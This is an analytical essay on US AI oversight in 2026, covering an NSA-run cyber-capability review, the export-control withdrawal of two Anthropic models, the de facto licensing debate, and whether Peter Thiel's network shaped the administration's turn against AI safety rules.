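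The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review roughly like this:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
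4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside partners get the model, and they may get it well before the public does. The order also repeats the draft's statement that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

Supporters of testing could find much to like in this. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark is a better basis for reviewing models than Biden's order was. Biden's computing threshold was only a rough guide to danger, while the NSA is supposed to measure a dangerous ability directly.

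But it measures only one such ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its own operators, would not become "covered" for that reason. CAISI could still test for such things, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported a week after the signing that officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments for the time being. The reporting requirement introduced under Biden did not return either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, from what a model might do by itself to threats such as cyberattacks.

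### Two models withdrawn

On June 12, ten days after disclaiming any licensing, the administration forced two models off the market. The Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) identifies the legal tool as export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and know-how from going abroad.

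Lutnick signed the letter. Amazon had raised concerns with Bessent about safety problems at Anthropic, according to Axios, but the government publicly cited little beyond national security.

The legal basis was shaky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a strained fit, since it is hard to say that a company has exported answers its model hasn't written yet. Commerce might have had a stronger legal case if it could have put the models themselves on its control list. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

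The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) quotes, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

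### A licence in all but name

No law or order requires an American company to get a licence before it releases a model. But Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the largest companies need one in practice. His October article in the legal journal Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), lists what outsiders still don't know about the scheme.

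Conner bases his case on the sequence of events. The government asked for voluntary cooperation, then showed that it could take away a company's best models overnight. Two weeks later, another company held back its own model at officials' request and waited for them to approve the launch. He grants that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that a company that has watched all of them will treat a request as a command. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, takes a similar view in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which calls the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

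Tillipman adds that the big AI companies face a subtler pressure because they all want to sell to the government. Agencies can prefer bidders whose models have been through the review, and such preferences tend to become requirements over time. This has already happened to cloud companies with FedRAMP, a federal security programme that began as guidance and became a practical condition of selling to agencies.

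"Licensing" seems about right as a description of policy in the summer of 2026, though there are some objections to it. The export controls lasted less than three weeks and hit one company, which the administration was already fighting in court. OpenAI did agree to wait. Conner himself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But in one respect the term makes the policy sound more regular than it was, because a normal licensing law has published criteria and some way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether a company may also show its model to a friendly government. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a watchdog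 group, is suing to see the framework.

Sacks had warned that voluntary review would turn into licensing, and within weeks something similar had happened. But Commerce did it through an export-control letter, which it could have sent without the June order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had expected case-by-case intervention if there was no order, but it happened even though the order had been issued.

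By then the people making policy had changed. Krishnan was leaving at the end of June, and Axios described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person continuing Krishnan's and Sacks's work in the White House. Bessent, Wiles and Lutnick had gained influence, and Cairncross was quarrelling with Bessent over how involved the Treasury should be.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

The president still listened to Sacks. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic". His alternative was for AI developers to ensure that their own technology is safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

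On September 14 Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference. With the audience listening, Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the reception as raucous and traces much of Trump's AI policy to the podcast's circle of investors.

Trump's tone softened within weeks. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. It is hard to find a consistent policy in these remarks,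 and Trump may not have intended one, but none of them restored a duty to report or test.

In November, Amodei set out what such a duty might look like. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading companies, and to let the government block dangerous training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in early December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", the same term he had used for Anthropic's lobbying fourteen months earlier.

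The charge doesn't fit this plan well. A compulsory wait hurts whoever is ahead the most, and Anthropic was at or near the front. A start-up with no model close to the frontier wouldn't have to wait, although if it caught up, it would face the same rules with less money to meet them. Sacks would have a stronger argument if he asked who gets to decide that a training run is too dangerous, since the administration had already shown in June how it might use such a power against a company it disliked.

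## Did Thiel's network cause the turn, or was the view already shared?

Vance, Sacks and Kratsios all had ties to Thiel and took part in the turn against AI safety. This could have happened in at least three ways, and each should have left different evidence.

- Direct influence means that Thiel, or someone acting on Thiel's ideas, changed what an official said or did. There ought to be meetings, drafts or advice, or at least officials using arguments that hardly anyone except Thiel makes.
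- Common ideology means that officials reached the same view from shared beliefs. People with no tie to Thiel should then hold it too, preferably from before the officials took office.
- Commercial interest means that people oppose rules that would cost them money. Their positions should follow their investments, and change when the investments change.

More than one of these explanations can be true, since an investor who stands to gain from light regulation usually also believes in it.

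### What Thiel did for the officials

The best evidence for influence is Vance's career, because Thiel did a great deal to put Vance in a position to give the Paris speech. Besides giving the $15 million, Thiel introduced Vance to Trump, according to Mathews's *How Peter Thiel's network of right-wing techies* (2024). The centre-left think tank Third Way reports in *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024) that Thiel introduced Vance to Sacks in 2021, and that Sacks then gave and raised money for the Senate campaign. Thiel and Marc Andreessen later lobbied for Vance to become Trump's running mate.

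He probably had much less influence on whether Biden's order survived. The Republican platform committee approved the promise to repeal it a week before Trump named Vance as his running mate. A different vice president might have given a less striking speech, but Trump would almost certainly still have repealed the order.

Kratsios worked for Thiel for longer than his job at Thiel Capital suggests. He was chief financial officer of Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, in 2014 and 2015, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. In 2020, more than four years before Paris, the White House budget office told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach to AI. Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, promoted that guidance. But it was also ordinary Republican policy, since the same administration was loosening rules on power plants and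 banks, which can be explained without Thiel.

Journalists have made larger claims. Fortune (2025) charted Thiel's connections in the Executive Office of the President and wrote that his circle was about to play an even bigger role in the world. RNZ (2025) says his wealth helped the rise of Trump and a new kind of right-wing politician, and cites the $1.25 million he gave to Trump's 2016 campaign. This reporting gives good reason to think that officials would speak to Thiel if he called, but it doesn't show what he would have asked for.

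Third Way comes closer to a claim about AI. Its memo called it "reasonable to infer" that Vance would act for the former PayPal executives inside a Trump White House. But this was a forecast, made a month before the election and based on Vance's friendships. The memo also profiles Andreessen and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt as people Vance listens to, so even if Vance was listening to investors, the memo doesn't show which one.

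There is no well-known report of Thiel advising the administration on AI policy. That is weak evidence that he didn't, since he could call Vance without anyone finding out, but it counts for something because this White House leaks. When Sacks phoned Trump in May 2026 to stop the executive order, reporters soon knew the time of the call and the gist of his argument. If Thiel had been lobbying as hard, reporters would probably have heard about it too.

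### Whose words were they?

Nobody seems to have publicly named the person who drafted the Paris speech. The Free Press assumed that Vance had help from a speechwriter but thought he clearly understood the subject. Sanger (2025), *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, lists the aides who attended Vance's meeting about trade with European Union leaders that afternoon, including his chief of staff, Jacob Reses, and his national security adviser, Andrew Baker. Either might have worked on the speech, but attending that meeting isn't evidence that he did.

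There is one piece of weak evidence for a link between the speech and Thiel's network. It comes from the newsletter From the New World, whose writer recalled that several people in the industry had asked him, in the weeks before the speech, what he would like to see. He was delighted with the result. In January he had argued in Pirate Wires that Biden's order had put American companies under "global AI governance", and that the new administration should end this on its first day. The founder of Pirate Wires, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Thiel's Founders Fund. The argument somewhat resembles Thiel's, but its complaint was about European and British regulators, and it blamed the rich donors behind AI safety groups. The people who asked for the writer's views may also have had no contact with Vance's staff.

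In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance complains that conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse". Thiel told The Harvard Salient, a conservative student paper, that technology stagnated because people became averse to risk and regulated science. The two complaints are similar, but complaints about risk aversion are very common among start-up investors.

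A closer match is Vance's remark that innovation had come to mean engineering "in the world of bits", whereas AI would transform "the world of atoms". Thiel has used this contrast for years. In Fortune (2014) he said there had been enormous progress in bits and much less in atoms, and he had made a similar complaint in the Yale talk that so impressed Vance. Vance may well have got the phrase from him, though Nicholas Negroponte of MIT had popularised the contrast in 1995. By March 2025 it was in common use, and Vance referred at Andreessen Horowitz's summit to "what we call the world of atoms", as though his audience already used the phrase.

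Vance also used the phrase to reach a different conclusion. Thiel doubts that AI will be enough to end the stagnation, while Vance compared AI to the steam engine. Brundage noticed that Vance sided with the economic populists against the technology right on jobs.

Vance did not argue in the speech that safety rules lead to a world government, the argument that most distinguishes Thiel from other opponents of regulation. He even told his hosts that "we need international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. Someone who had accepted Thiel's argument would hardly have asked for that, since Thiel objects to global regimes as such. Vance objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American companies, which is a complaint about trade and sovereignty.

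His remark about "one-world governance" came nineteen months later, after newspapers around the world had reported on Thiel's lectures, so he could have picked up the idea from Thiel. But American Christians worried about one-world government long before Thiel. The television preacher Pat Robertson published a bestseller about it in 1991.

### The other investors

If influence is measured by whether officials repeat a person's distinctive words, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had more of it than Thiel. Vance promised in Paris to keep "big tech, little tech" on a level playing field. Seven months earlier, in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz had published "The Little Tech Agenda", which argued that government should stop favouring large technology companies over start-ups. Andreessen had also been arguing since 2023, as Vance later did, that incumbents who ask for safety rules should be viewed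 with suspicion.

Vance has more or less acknowledged the debt. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), given a month after Paris, he said he was "very moved by Marc's manifesto", probably meaning Andreessen's 2020 essay urging Americans to build things again. He also called himself a huge fan of both men, though he may have been flattering them because they were hosting the conference. Still, the evidence that Andreessen influenced the Paris speech includes a slogan, this public compliment and his investment in Vance's firm. Third Way points out that the little tech agenda echoes Thiel's own view that giant companies are too cautious to invent much. An idea could therefore have started with Thiel and reached Vance as Andreessen's, and the text of a speech wouldn't show that.

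Andreessen didn't work for Thiel or depend on him for money. If both men were telling Vance roughly the same thing, losing either one's influence might have changed very little.

### Trump changes his mind, somewhat

In February 2024 Trump called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", but by July he was campaigning on a promise to get rid of the rules on it. Wright (2024), in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs’ Populist*, attributes the change to Trump's new friends in Silicon Valley.

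The dates are consistent with Thiel's network having caused the turn. In June Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco mansion, where some guests urged Trump to pick Vance as his running mate, the *New York Times* reported. In July Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump. According to Techdirt, they had said they would support any candidate who backed the little tech agenda. Horowitz described a dinner at which Trump told them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because otherwise China would.

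But Trump had already promised to cancel Biden's order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, two months before he called AI the most dangerous thing out there. There he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The platform likewise accused the order of imposing left-wing ideas as well as holding back innovation. So the promise seems to have come from anger about censorship, while the donors gave Trump a more optimistic reason to keep it. According to Horowitz, Trump was still afraid of AI that summer but had become more afraid of losing to China. Horowitz is not a neutral witness, but he had no obvious reason to invent Trump's fear of AI.

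People outside Thiel's circle could anticipate the administration's position on AI. On December 16, 2024, before the administration took office, the political scientist Jon Askonas predicted in Lee's *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era* how Vance would rank the main threats from AI if asked: China first, then censorship, then the effect on the economy, with AI safety somewhere further down. Eight weeks later, Vance gave a speech about more or less those topics.

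Askonas also said that existential risk was not a persuasive reason to do anything in Washington. At a Biden-era meeting connected with State Department work on AI, he had been pleasantly surprised that fairly senior civil servants were more sceptical of the safety arguments than some of the technical experts were. This is the impression of one man who welcomed that scepticism. If it is even roughly right, Biden's policy had less support than its critics supposed, and a new president needed little persuading to drop it.

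The welcome the speech got from business and free-market groups also suggests that the view was already shared, since they didn't need Thiel to persuade them that regulation slows things down. The US Chamber of Commerce, where Richards works, has argued against regulation since long before Thiel was born. The R Street Institute's phrase "permissionless innovation" was the title of a 2014 book by Adam Thierer, who later joined the institute.

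### Following the money

Askonas has a plausible explanation for why investors in particular became so hostile to regulation. For about twenty years they could make fortunes from software, which few laws touched. Most of the easy money had gone by the middle of the 2010s, and on his account their politics changed because they moved into fields that were already regulated, such as energy, robotics and medicine.

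In 2024, positions on AI rules matched financial interests quite closely. Wright notes that the heads of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI said regulation was necessary, while venture capitalists with stakes in smaller companies said the rules would lock in the leading companies' advantage. Thiel had invested heavily in companies that release open-source models, which anyone may copy and alter, and Andreessen was one of the most vocal supporters of such models.

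Vance also supported open-source models, which Wright finds hard to reconcile with Vance's other views. Vance wanted light regulation so that America could beat China, but Chinese developers were freely copying American open-source models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said that spring that most Chinese models were based on Meta's Llama. Someone who cared only about China would have worried about this more than Vance did, while someone listening to investors in open-source companies might not have. But Vance also thought open models would let people escape the politics of companies like Google, so ideology can also explain why he held both views.

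Commercial interest does not explain Thiel's position well. Founders Fund helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, which presumably gave him a financial reason to be less critical of the company's views on safety. But that autumn he told his Nashville audience that effective altruism had brainwashed much of the industry.

Most of the campaign money for the 2026 elections came from outside Thiel's network. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, mostly from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Joe Lonsdale, who is part of Thiel's network, was also an early backer. Leading the Future supports candidates who want a single, light set of national rules for AI. Two years earlier, Brockman's colleague Sam Altman had asked the Senate to introduce AI licensing. In between,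 state legislators had started writing bills that would bind OpenAI, and it is easier for a company to accept regulation in general than a specific bill that would restrict it.

The other group, Innovation Council Action, is closer to the White House. Sacks endorsed it at its launch in March 2026, when it pledged to spend $100 million on the midterms. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah corporate filing that names three directors. Mark Woolway is president of Craft Ventures, Sacks's firm, and Brian Murray is its chief operating officer. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be the fundraiser who manages Vance's donor relations. Craft says it is not a donor or otherwise involved, and that its employees may sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity.

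The $100 million never turned up. The group set up a PAC and dissolved it without raising or spending anything, and Hashim found no record of gifts to other PACs. The group has become more active lately. It registered a lobbyist in the autumn, regularly posts videos of Sacks and Jensen Huang, and has repeated Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture.

Neither group can have caused the turn, because Trump revoked Biden's order before either existed. The groups are better evidence of who wants the policy to last, including Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and some close associates of Sacks and Vance. Thiel is at most marginally involved.

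The same goes for the *All-In* circle. Basu found that David Friedberg, one of Sacks's co-hosts, sits on the president's science council with Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg. People were mentioning another co-host, Chamath Palihapitiya, as a possible AI czar. A White House spokesman replied that Trump listens to a variety of experts. Delian Asparouhov, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, was among the hosts when the administration launched its AI Action Plan (Fortune, 2025). But Sacks was the one Trump listened to, and he had himself raised money for Trump and could call him directly.

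### Does knowing Thiel predict anything?

Musk, Thiel's old PayPal colleague, is the obvious test of whether ties to Thiel turned people against AI safety. He supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in 2024, and backed Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026.

Musk is an imperfect counterexample. Askonas suggested that Musk's support for SB 1047 might have been a clever way to hamper rivals in California while he built xAI in Texas.

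That explanation doesn't quite work, because the bill would have covered any large developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. A better objection is that Musk was among those who spoke to Trump just before the White House called off the signing in May 2026. He has been on both sides of the question in a single year. He was also as much Thiel's rival as his colleague throughout, and never depended on Thiel as Vance did.

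There are many other cases. Sacks supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to Third Way, while Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention. Thiel mentored Altman and invested in him, and gave early money to Yudkowsky's institute. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, held a Thiel fellowship for young people who leave university. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars. In 2023 the institute organised the open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models.

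People outside Thiel's network also held this view. Fortune (2025) named Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios as the people pushing for rapid deployment and minimal regulation from inside the White House. Of the three, Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz.

Charts of Thiel's associates are weak evidence that his network caused the turn. Thiel has funded or worked with a large share of Silicon Valley, so almost any group of technology people in government will include some of his associates. Andreessen sat on Facebook's board with him for more than a decade. Lucy Guo, another of Thiel's fellows, co-founded Scale AI, where Kratsios later worked, which gives Kratsios a second link to Thiel. A useful count would also include the associates who favour safety rules and the officials who oppose them but don't know Thiel.

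Lists of officials who own Palantir shares are even weaker evidence. The company joined the S&P 500 in September 2024, so anyone with an S&P 500 index fund owns a little of it. An official with a large direct holding has a conflict of interest over government software contracts, but whether CAISI tests a new model from Anthropic makes little difference to Palantir's share price.

Better evidence would be drafts of the Paris speech with the names of the people who commented on them, messages between Thiel's staff and Vance's, and call records from the weeks around the January 2025 orders. Most of these fall under the Presidential Records Act. The public can't request them until five years after Trump leaves office, and he can keep some confidential advice closed for up to twelve. But Kratsios's office has to answer freedom-of-information requests now, though it may withhold internal deliberations.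 His correspondence with his former employer would be a sensible first request.
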